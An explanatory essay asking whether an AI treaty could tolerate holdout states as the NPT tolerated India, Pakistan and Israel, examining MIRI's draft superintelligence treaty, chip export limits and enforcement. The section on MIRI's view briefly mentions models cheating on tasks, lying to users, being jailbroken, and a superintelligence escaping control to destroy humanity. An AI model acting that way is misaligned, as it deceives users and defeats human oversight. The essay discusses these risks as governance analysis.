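# Can an AI treaty tolerate holdout states as the nuclear regime tolerated India, Pakistan and Israel?

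## What the nuclear treaty asks of states, and what an AI treaty would ask

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), almost every state has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and five states that already had them promised not to spread them. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. Other governments eventually came to tolerate this, and the treaty kept gaining members.

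Some advocates of an international treaty on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) see the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a precedent. Holdouts, meaning states that stay out of a treaty or leave it while able or trying to do what it restricts, are a problem for this comparison. The nuclear regime has survived at least four: India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Several proposals for an AI treaty assume that one could not survive even a single holdout, because a state that built an AI system far beyond human abilities and lost control of it would endanger everyone else.

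The nuclear regime did well compared with what people feared in the 1960s. President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s, and today nine have nuclear weapons. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, argued in the magazine *Asterisk* (2023) that the number stayed low mainly because most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks of building a bomb and decided against it. The treaty helped by adding to the drawbacks, and it could count as a success without working on every government.

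### The terms of the NPT

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has since built nuclear weapons. India first tested a device in 1974, so joining would mean giving up its arsenal. To admit the holdouts with their weapons, members would have had to amend the treaty. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites.

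Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand the weapons to "any recipient whatsoever" and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state get them. In exchange, all parties keep the right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and a claim to share in the technology. All parties also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline.

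The IAEA checks compliance through inspections and accounting called safeguards. A non-nuclear-weapon state must accept them on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, while the five recognised powers accept them only at facilities they choose to offer. As Robichaud points out, the IAEA can hold a state only to what that state has accepted. About 140 states have accepted the stricter rules that it drew up after inspectors missed a covert weapons programme in Iraq. For 61 states in 2024, the IAEA could conclude only that the material they had declared stayed in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared. The IAEA cannot punish states itself. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, describes how inspectors report to the board, which can refer a state to the UN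 Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

A less famous clause in Article III matters a good deal for holdouts. Every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, undertakes not to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to "any non-nuclear-weapon State" for peaceful purposes unless safeguards apply to the material. The recipient need not be a party, so the clause binds treaty members that supply India even though India itself has not joined.

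A party may also withdraw under Article X if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice, with a statement of those events. The withdrawing state judges its own reasons. North Korea is the only state to have invoked the article. It gave notice in 1993, suspended it, and in January 2003 announced that it was leaving at once, on the ground that it had already served the notice period. Governments still dispute whether the withdrawal was legally valid, so counts of the membership differ. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) gives 191 members, including North Korea, while The Conversation's *A new nuclear arms race is accelerating* (2026) gives 190 and treats North Korea as having renounced the treaty.

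The exit clause is still relevant. In November 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran that year, Iranian members of parliament were debating withdrawal from the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ten days later, a deputy named Azizi said that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaited a decision from the country's authorities, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

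### Why a holdout breaks no promise

India did not violate the NPT when it tested its bomb, because it had never agreed to the treaty. Under Article 34 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which codifies how treaties work, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Article 35 adds that the outside state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. A parallel 1986 convention contains nearly the same version of Article 34 for treaties that involve international organisations. The commentary *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025) treats the rule as a fundamental principle and describes drafters who argued mostly about its consequences and exceptions.

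One exception is custom, since under Article 38 a treaty's rule can bind outsiders if states come to recognise it as general law. This would be of little help to a new AI treaty, because that recognition must be widespread, and a state that refuses to sign will presumably refuse to recognise the rule as well. The Security Council can also bypass consent, because Chapter VII of the UN Charter allows it to impose measures that bind every UN member.

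Article 52 also makes a treaty void if it was procured by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter. If a coalition bombed a state without the Security Council's authority until it signed, the treaty would be void. The article does not mention trade sanctions or withheld technology, and proposals for bringing reluctant states into an AI treaty rely heavily on that omission.

Under the same convention, a party to a treaty with no withdrawal clause generally cannot leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must then give at least twelve months' notice. The NPT's drafters instead chose to allow withdrawal on three months' notice. The drafters of an AI treaty could choose differently, though a state might reasonably hesitate to join a treaty it could never leave.

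### What an AI treaty would restrict

Modern AI systems, or models, are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers by running enormous amounts of data through the model on specialised chips and adjusting the weights slightly after each step. Once training ends, the weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish the file, which makes the model open-weight. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, and it can be counted in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

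The strictest proposals stem from the worry that developers might build superintelligence (ASI) before they know how to make it do what they intend, and that no one could then switch it off. ASI means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and nobody has built it.

Since nobody can inspect a system that does not yet exist, a treaty would have to restrict the steps towards it. The usual candidates are large training runs, stocks of advanced chips and some kinds of research. The more chips a state has, the faster it can finish a training run. Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty capped training runs at 10^25 operations and that a chip performs 10^15 operations a second, about what a leading AI chip of 2022 could do. One chip would do about 8.6 × 10^19 operations in a day, so reaching the cap would take some 116,000 chip-days. A thousand chips would need nearly four months.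 Ten thousand would need twelve days, or perhaps a month allowing for the time chips spend waiting for data. A state with a large stock of chips could therefore give three months' notice, as under the NPT, start a forbidden run the day after the notice expired, and have a good chance of finishing it before other governments had agreed on a response. A cap on training alone would therefore give little protection, which is why some proposals would limit or monitor the chips as well.

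An AI treaty would also cover research, because better methods get more out of the same chips. A cap on computing power that is safe one year may be too loose a few years later, even if nobody breaks it.

Chips play roughly the same part in AI control as enriched uranium and plutonium do in nuclear control, because they are a scarce input that inspectors can find and count. Robichaud thought compute the most likely choke point for AI, since the server clusters for large models are expensive and visible enough to locate. He also saw where the parallel fails. Nuclear safeguards exist to keep peaceful material out of weapons, and inspectors know what a peaceful reactor looks like. With AI, it is hard to tell from outside what a cluster is doing, and a commercial system that escapes control would be as dangerous as a military one. The NPT lets states keep nuclear energy if they give up nuclear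 weapons, a bargain with no equally clean counterpart in AI. An AI treaty might let members keep today's models and forbid only what lies beyond some threshold, but someone would have to decide where to set it without a clear marker like a nuclear test explosion.

As of December 2026 no treaty restricts any of this. The most concrete step between the two leading AI powers was a modest one in September 2026, when the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel, according to a Reuters report carried in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). Any wider approach to safety depends on those two cooperating, as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) put it that month. Wasil and colleagues list proposals for a joint international AI project,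 for bodies that set standards and certify national regulators, and for institutions that would detect unauthorised development. Holdouts matter most to the last of these, and to the draft agreements that would ban superintelligence outright.

### Who must join, whom the rules reach, and what refusal costs

Anyone drafting an AI treaty has to decide whether every state must join, which rules will affect states that do not, and what members may do to a state that refuses.

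The NPT came into force once the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union, the United States and forty other signatories had ratified it. France and China, both nuclear powers by then, stayed out until 1992. Several states with active weapons programmes also stayed out, and Robichaud likens the treaty of those early years to "a white picket fence — more signal than barrier". The treaty grew stronger later, which is encouraging for an AI treaty if it too has time to strengthen slowly, but much less so if a dangerous AI system could arrive within a few years. An AI treaty could likewise start with the handful of states that have the chips and the skilled people, and try to draw in the rest by sharing benefits, as the nuclear and chemical weapons bodies do with peaceful technology.

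A treaty affects non-members mainly through the rules it sets for members. The supplier clause in Article III of the nuclear treaty works this way, and an AI treaty could similarly forbid members to export advanced chips to non-members or to publish the weights of powerful models. Inspecting a non-member requires its consent. Even the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose members may not refuse a challenge inspection that can begin within twelve hours of notice, has no such right over a state outside its convention. Some non-members accept limited inspection. The IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* page lists India, Pakistan and Israel, none of them parties to the nuclear treaty, as having concluded agreements that cover specific items.

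The NPT has almost no provisions on states that refuse to join. Its preamble recalls the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force, and none of its articles sets a penalty for staying out. Governments that wanted to stop a weapons programme have had to rely on the Security Council or their own view of self-defence for authority, or act without it. The strictest draft AI treaties would write the escalation into the agreement, from sanctions up to destroying hardware. That would settle what members are willing to do, but it would not by itself make those actions lawful against a state that never signed.

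### Tolerating non-membership and tolerating the capability

South Sudan is not a party to the NPT, but it has no nuclear weapons and no programme to build them. Other governments tolerate its non-membership, which worries them little and has few consequences.

Tolerating a holdout's capability means accepting that a state outside the treaty has the restricted weapon or, in the case of AI, the restricted system. Other governments came to tolerate both India, Pakistan and Israel staying outside the nuclear treaty and their having the weapons, though nothing in the treaty provides for this. The IAEA's annual conclusions cover the whole declared nuclear programme for most states, but for these three they cover only the items each has placed under safeguards, which do not include the weapons.

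North Korea shows that tolerating a capability is also different from failing to prevent it. The country has a nuclear arsenal despite Security Council sanctions, and most governments refuse to accept that arsenal. After enough years the difference may be mostly diplomatic, but it still affects how other would-be nuclear powers expect to be treated.

An AI treaty could distinguish more deliberately than the NPT did between tolerating a state's refusal to sign and tolerating its building what the treaty forbids. It could leave a state free not to sign and still deny it the chips for a forbidden training run. The absence of a state with almost no data centres would then matter as little as South Sudan's absence from the NPT, and pursuing its signature would be a waste of effort. The hard cases are states that could build the forbidden system. Governments came to terms with the Indian, Pakistani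 and Israeli bombs after those bombs existed, when they could see what they were accepting. If a superintelligence might escape control as soon as someone builds it, governments would have to decide earlier, while a holdout has only a large stock of chips and an ordinary-looking reason for owning them.

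## How the nuclear regime accommodated India, Pakistan and Israel

Governments accommodated the three holdouts outside the treaty, one at a time and mostly through Washington. Israel got a secret understanding in 1969. Pakistan got waivers of American sanctions that came and went with the wars in Afghanistan, and India got a public exemption from the rules on nuclear trade in 2008. In each case tolerance was the fallback when prevention failed. *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller, 2015) argues that the United States tried to stop Israel, Pakistan and South Africa from building the bomb and, when that failed, tried to prevent further steps such as testing. Many other accounts hold that it did little to stop its friends.

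### Israel

Israel had a nuclear device by 1967, according to *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. American officials concluded only in 1968 and 1969 that Israel was close to a usable bomb. Israel wanted to buy F-4 Phantom jets, which gave them obvious leverage. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, tried to make the sale conditional on Israel signing the NPT, but failed.

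Israel had already promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East, and Warnke argued with the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, about what "introduce" meant. Warnke thought a country introduced nuclear weapons once it had all the parts of one, while Rabin thought it had to test a weapon or publicly acknowledge having one. President Johnson told Warnke not to press the point, and each government formally kept its own interpretation in the letters that finalized the sale. Under Rabin's interpretation, Israel could build bombs and keep its promise as long as it neither tested nor announced them.

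The Nixon administration debated the same question in 1969. Burr and Cohen (2014), historians who edited a later release of documents, describe a near consensus among senior officials that Israel's programme was dangerous. The State and Defense Departments both wanted Israel to sign the NPT and stop its programme, though Defense wanted to push harder and sooner. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote that a failure to apply pressure would make the United States party to "a conspiracy with Israel". History News Network's *Nixon Papers Recall Concerns on Israel's Weapons* quotes a warning from Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that Israel was probably more likely than almost any other country to use its nuclear weapons. But Kissinger also thought that public knowledge of the bomb was almost as dangerous as the bomb itself, so secrecy alone would protect much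 of what Washington cared about.

Nixon refused to withhold Phantom jets from Israel. Cancelling the sale would have been politically disastrous at home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts*, and without the threat of withholding the jets his officials had nothing to bargain with. On 29 July 1969 they asked the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, about the NPT, Israel's missiles and what Israel meant by its pledge not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. He gave no answers and left the matter for Prime Minister Golda Meir's visit.

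Nixon and Meir met alone on 26 September. Neither country's archives appear to hold a record of what they agreed. Later documents suggest that Meir promised not to test nuclear weapons, declare them or make them visible, and that the White House stopped pressing Israel in return. Kissinger also obtained a private assurance that Israel would not become a nuclear power, which he thought would help the administration justify ending the pressure. In February 1970 Rabin told him that Israel had no intention of signing the NPT. The White House then ended the annual American visits to Israel's nuclear site at Dimona, where the last team had complained that its hosts prevented a full examination. By 1975, according to the National Security Archive, the State Department was refusing to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb, although US intelligence was convinced of it.

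Israel still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Apart from that silence, the understanding cost it very little.

### India

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called it peaceful. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had sold to India and that used American heavy water. India had promised both countries to use their supplies only for peaceful purposes. Kissinger, the American secretary of state, wanted a quiet response and cabled the next day that organising a worldwide reaction would be "highly unwise" (Kissinger, 1974). He argued that it would antagonise India to no benefit, since the test must reflect a long-term programme, and would have only a marginal effect on what other countries did. In a cable later that month, now in the National Security Archive, American officials judged that India had expected criticism but no effective retaliation,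 and that foreign pressure might even strengthen its government at home.

The more lasting response was the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a supply cartel of sorts. Kissinger chose a small, low-visibility meeting of the main nuclear exporters over a large public conference, and seven governments (Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union) founded the group. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how hard it was to recruit France, which was itself outside the NPT and did not want to appear to be ganging up on other non-members. France joined once Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus.

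The Nuclear Suppliers Group's voluntary guidelines of 1975 listed exports that should go ahead only under IAEA safeguards. They also asked for restraint in selling the technology for enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that yield bomb material. George Vest, the State Department official who helped found the group, thought the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a state from developing weapons by itself. The group stopped meeting in 1978 and resumed only after the Gulf War, when governments learned how far Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme had advanced.

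The rule that isolated India came in 1992, eighteen years after its first nuclear test. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed not to sell most nuclear goods to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless it opened all its nuclear sites to inspection. That shut out India, which would not open its military sites.

India tested again in May 1998, this time openly as a weapons power. Washington imposed sanctions, unlike in 1974, as *What US thought of India's 1974 nuke test* (Krishnaswami, 2007) points out, and the Security Council condemned the tests in Resolution 1172. In the *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (White House, 2005), Bush said he would seek changes to US law and international rules so that India could buy reactors and fuel. Singh promised to separate civilian from military facilities and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards.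 He also promised to keep up India's moratorium on testing, tighten its export controls, and withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lacked it.

Both governments told their own publics that they had conceded nothing important. An American official said the next day that the United States was not recognising India as a nuclear-weapon state, and Singh assured his parliament that nothing in the statement limited the weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group. Both were largely right, since India kept its bombs without gaining the legal status and was already observing the moratorium.

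Congress changed the law in December 2006, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group, by then 45 governments, still had to agree. The group met in Vienna in September 2008, and the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* describes three days of heavy American lobbying. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led calls to end trade if India tested again and to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to it. India demanded a "clean" exemption, free of such conditions. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand apparently held out longest, and gave way after India's foreign minister publicly repeated the country's pledge to maintain its moratorium on testing.

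The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) allows members to sell to India's safeguarded civilian facilities even though the rest of its programme stays closed to inspectors. The group consults if a member thinks circumstances require it. No clause ends trade after a nuclear test, and because the group decides by consensus, one member could block a cut-off. New Zealand and several others declared that they expected the exemption to lapse if India tested, but that is only their reading. American law, by contrast, requires US trade to stop after a test unless the president intervenes.

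The House approved the US-India agreement by 298 votes to 117 and the Senate by 86 to 13, and it came into force in December 2008. France and Russia signed their own agreements with India, and a French company delivered 300 tonnes of uranium. In 2010 the Obama administration backed full Indian membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which was formed in response to India's nuclear test. American firms had not started nuclear trade with India by mid-2012, partly because Indian law made reactor suppliers liable for accidents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*.

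### Pakistan

In 1976 Congress passed the Symington amendment, which barred aid to states outside the NPT that started enriching uranium for weapons. The Carter administration used it to suspend aid to Pakistan in 1979 after discovering an enrichment plant at Kahuta. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the channel for American aid to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the Reagan administration persuaded Congress to waive the sanctions for five years, as the National Security Archive recounts.

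The waiver had conditions. In December 1982 Reagan told Pakistan's ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, that he would not accept Pakistan assembling or testing a device, passing on the technology, breaking safeguards, or reprocessing fuel outside them. American officials found that Zia had lied about the programme, but the National Security Archive shows that this finding conflicted with the priority of the war. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr 2015) documents an internal argument over whether to enforce the "red lines" at all.

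In 1985 Congress added the Pressler amendment, which made aid to Pakistan depend on a yearly certification that the country did not possess a nuclear device. In January 1988 the White House was still defending a further waiver of the Symington amendment, for 30 months, with near-full funding. It argued that cutting aid would harm American strategic interests and that Pakistan still honoured crucial limits (Reagan Library, 1988).

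The United States finally banned aid to Pakistan in 1990, after concluding that it was developing nuclear weapons. According to an AFP report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the ban came soon after Soviet troops left Afghanistan, and officials had known for years that the programme was heading towards weapons. Pakistan tested in 1998, days after India, and incurred new sanctions. In September 2001, within two weeks of the attacks on New York and Washington, President Bush waived the nuclear sanctions on both countries because he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

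The Nuclear Suppliers Group has never given Pakistan an exemption like India's. The scientist who led Pakistan's enrichment program had sold its technology abroad, which broke one of Reagan's four conditions and made a civilian nuclear deal much harder to defend.

### North Korea and the count of nine

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, and in the early 1990s IAEA inspectors found that it had secretly extracted plutonium. It gave notice that it would leave the treaty but suspended the notice, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The country then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

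No one offered North Korea a waiver or an understanding like those that India, Pakistan and Israel got. It had used its years as an NPT member to get closer to the bomb, and its weapons threatened American allies. Some of the opposition may be eroding, though. The final draft at the 2026 NPT review conference dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected (Flatoff and Kimball 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). If North Korea does come to be tolerated, the United States will not be the one protecting it.

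North Korea brings the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. In 1963 Kennedy warned that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. The actual number in 1975 was six, or seven counting India, which had tested a single device. Robichaud's essay in *Asterisk* traces Kennedy's pessimism to a secret study by his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight states that might have the bomb by 1973. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built one, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany did not. After India's test the CIA listed ten more states with the potential and the incentive to build a bomb, but only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have built one since then. South Africa later dismantled its six warheads.

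So the three tolerated programmes did not set off a general rush, though one domino did fall, since Pakistan was plainly responding to India.

### What made tolerance possible

Nuclear arsenals grow slowly. India held its second round of nuclear tests 24 years after its first explosion. In between, other governments could watch how India used the capability, and they created supply controls and tightened them. They later relaxed those controls for India. The suppliers took more than a year to agree on their first guidelines and most of two decades to agree on their most important rule. This gradual approach works only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

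The arsenals also stayed small compared with those of the superpowers. The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 percent of them American or Russian, according to Swedish figures in an AFP report on Space War. A new nuclear state could frighten its neighbours badly, but it could not overturn the global balance, and the older powers could still threaten to retaliate if it used a weapon. Deterrence is unpleasant to depend on, but it meant that other states could accept an Indian or Israeli bomb without trusting India or Israel completely.

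According to the record at the National Security Archive, Kissinger told a staff meeting in August 1974 that any new nuclear state would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States, so other governments should share the work of stopping it. He could treat each new bomb as mainly a regional problem because a bomb harms only the places where someone uses it. The strictest AI proposals are based on the opposite assumption, that an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten every country wherever it was built.

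Patrons mattered at least as much. American aid to Pakistan stopped in 1979, a few months before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, resumed in 1981, stopped again after the Soviet withdrawal and resumed in 2001. Pakistan's nuclear programme kept advancing for most of that period, so the sanctions followed Washington's need for Pakistan much more closely than Pakistan's nuclear activity. In her book *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, Or Rabinowitz found a similar pattern, in which American governments informally agreed to overlook the nuclear programmes of Israel, South Africa and Pakistan as long as those countries did not test.

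American alarm also depended on which state was involved. In a historians' roundtable published by ISSF, Sarkar writes that the Chinese and Indian tests made American officials fear a chain reaction in a way that the British and French tests and Israel's capability never did, and she asks whether a North-South divide explains the difference. But the United States did not tolerate nuclear programmes in every friendly state. As Rabinowitz and Miller note, it went to great lengths to keep the bomb from Taiwan, South Korea and West Germany, all of which depended on American protection. Israel depended on American jets in 1969, but its supporters in American politics made it hard for Washington to use that dependence as leverage.

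The bargains with the holdouts could also draw a convenient line at testing. A nuclear test is a discrete event that outsiders can usually detect, so a promise not to test was easy to make and fairly easy to check. Meir and Zia could both continue their weapons programs while keeping it, and India's moratorium is still the main commitment its trading partners could hold it to. AI development has no comparably clear marker.

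### What tolerance cost

The case against tolerance is that it showed other states they could benefit from staying outside the NPT. In *Israel, India, and Pakistan*, written for the Arms Control Association during the Bush administration, Miller and Scheinman argued that Washington had come to see the three programmes as something to "manage" rather than reverse, and that this weakened the norm against the bomb. The India waiver was the clearest example. NPT members had given up nuclear weapons partly for access to civilian technology, and the waiver gave India that access while letting it keep its weapons. After the 2008 vote, one diplomat commented to Reuters, "NPT RIP?", and another described complete silence in the room when the decision passed.

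No member left the treaty over the waiver, and none has left since North Korea. The damage is easier to see in what members can no longer agree on at the conferences they hold every five years to review the treaty. At a preparatory meeting for the 2026 conference, one group complained that the chair's summary had left out its call for all parties to put more pressure on Israel to join. That grievance goes back at least to 1995, when members extended the treaty indefinitely and also adopted a resolution on the Middle East. The 2015 conference failed when the United States blocked consensus over a plan for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Israel's arsenal was a large part of that dispute, even though Israel had no vote at the conference.

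The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without agreement. It was the third failure in a row and, according to Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, the first such run in the half-century of reviews. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran refused and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Its delegates complained that Israel, which had never accepted the treaty's limits, had bombed the inspected facilities of a state that had accepted them. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who chaired the conference, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Elbahtimy rejects the "self-soothing" view that outcome documents hardly matter, arguing that a treaty's strength comes from its members' continued investment in it.

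Tolerating the holdouts probably made these disputes worse, but many of them would exist anyway. The 2022 conference failed over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant, which had nothing to do with the holdouts, and the dispute in 2026 was mainly about Iran, a member. Sethi and Samudra (2026) trace the rifts to structural problems that have worsened for decades. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the recognised nuclear powers that they could not expect others to keep their promises while neglecting their own promise to disarm.

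Luck is hard to rule out as a reason India and Pakistan have avoided nuclear war. In the mid-1980s, American officials worried that India might launch a pre-emptive strike on Pakistan's nuclear facilities. The two countries fought in Kashmir in 1999, a year after their nuclear tests, and exchanged missile and air strikes for four days in May 2025. Neither used a nuclear weapon in these crises, but 28 years without nuclear use since the 1998 tests is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly risk of nuclear use between them had been 2 percent, the chance of getting through those 28 years without it would still have been about 57 percent. If the yearly risk had been 0.1 percent, the chance would have been about 97 percent, which is less than twice as high.

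## The view that no holdout may be allowed to build superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a treaty can tolerate states that decline to sign it, at least for a while, but cannot let any state build superintelligence. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, and Soares is its president. They published a book on the subject, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would be a catastrophe, but most of humanity would probably survive it, and other governments have lived with the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares think no government could live with the equivalent risk from superintelligence.

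### Why one builder would be enough

On this view, anyone who builds a superintelligence with present methods will lose control of it, and it would then kill people everywhere, whichever country built it. A treaty that stops all but one state from building superintelligence would therefore fail.

The expected loss of control comes from how developers make AI systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for MIRI's Technical Governance Team, point out that engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. Nobody can look at the trained parameters and say why the model made a particular choice, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. Developers also still fail at easier problems, since users can word requests so that a model breaks its developer's rules, and models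 sometimes cheat on tasks and lie to users. People can recover from these failures today, but Scher and colleagues expect much harder ones to appear only once a system is too capable for anyone to recover. They do not defend the claim in full, and a review of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls its central thesis unproven.

The claim that the harm would be global rests partly on how MIRI's agreement defines superintelligence, as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Any AI that fits this definition endangers every country, so the dispute is over whether developers are about to build such a system and whether it would turn against people.

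Scher and colleagues would set the limit well below superintelligence because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, somewhat less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and monitor runs above 10^22.

They also argue that a few cautious countries could not solve the problem by themselves. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

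Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of disaster, but Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a ban, since governments impose strict rules on industries such as nuclear power to prevent accidents that are far less likely and far less deadly.

The book's website carries a draft treaty whose first article commits each party not to build superintelligence. According to an annotation to *Article I*, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel got the bomb without signing it, and North Korea got it after leaving. It adds that a non-signatory's creation of even one superintelligence would be "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange, and must be treated accordingly".

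### Two drafts, two kinds of council

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the full text on the book's website, would create an International Superintelligence Agency open to every state. A 15-member council would oversee the agency, with five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected members. Most decisions would need a simple majority.

MIRI's agreement, published in November 2025, shares much of its wording with the book's treaty, including the annotation about India, Pakistan and Israel. But its council starts with only the United States and China, each with a veto. The two could later admit others, and they could amend the agreement between themselves, whereas every party must accept an amendment to the book's treaty. MIRI's version looks easier for Washington and Beijing to accept. It may also produce more holdouts, because a country like India,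 which has long objected to the nuclear treaty as discriminatory, would be accepting rules that two other governments could rewrite.

### What a state outside would face

Under both drafts, only parties may own or operate AI chips that, if unsupervised, could lead to superintelligence. Parties may not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a non-party unless the treaty's technical body approves, and its default is to refuse. Sales of other advanced chips, including smartphone processors, also need approval. These rules are much stricter than the nuclear treaty's supplier clause, which allows sales to non-parties under safeguards.

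A non-party could still rent computing power in a member state, because inspectors would be monitoring the chips there. The commentary on both drafts mentions closing that route too if necessary. The presumption of denial would also leave room for a technical body to make an exception for a friendly holdout, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did for India. In MIRI's version, either China or the United States could veto the exception.

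A holdout needs more than chips, so parties must also not help anyone with banned research, whether by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The wording is meant to cover cross-border arrangements, such as a company in one country hiring someone in another to operate chips in a third. In a post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI says these duties "travel with people and organizations". Researchers who move to a non-party state to continue banned work would risk arrest.

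In practice this would depend on each party prosecuting researchers under its own law, since a treaty binds governments. Both drafts require each party to set up or empower an agency to impose penalties. The book's treaty would also let the international agency monitor the employment and whereabouts of people who used to do restricted research, while MIRI's agreement mentions only their employment. MIRI would also offer them paid work on safer topics, which would make them more expensive for a holdout to hire. The precedent is a centre that governments founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

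Parties may choose whether to help monitor non-parties. The drafters thought that giving the treaty's technical body its own self-sufficient intelligence service would be unprecedented. They also thought it unnecessary, because governments that feared superintelligence would watch for dangerous projects anyway.

Article XII of both drafts allows "protective actions" against parties and non-parties. A party may act if it has credible evidence that a state or anyone else is trying, or is about to try, to develop superintelligence in breach of the limits. Both drafts presume that unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, which would make that aim easier to prove. The drafters estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common AI processor, would take two years to perform 10^24 operations. At that rate, a thousand would take about 12 days.

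Except in emergencies, a party must try milder measures first. It can restrict trade, impose sanctions, freeze assets, refuse visas or appeal to the Security Council. If those fail, it may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips, or destroy the hardware by military force. It must limit harm to civilians where practical and explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. It may not use the operation to annex territory or overthrow a government.

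Any single party can decide to act, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. Other parties promise not to retaliate against a proper protective action or treat it as aggression. A non-party has made no such promise, so the treaty does not stop it from retaliating. Article XII refers to non-parties acting "in violation of" the other articles, though a state cannot violate a treaty it never accepted.

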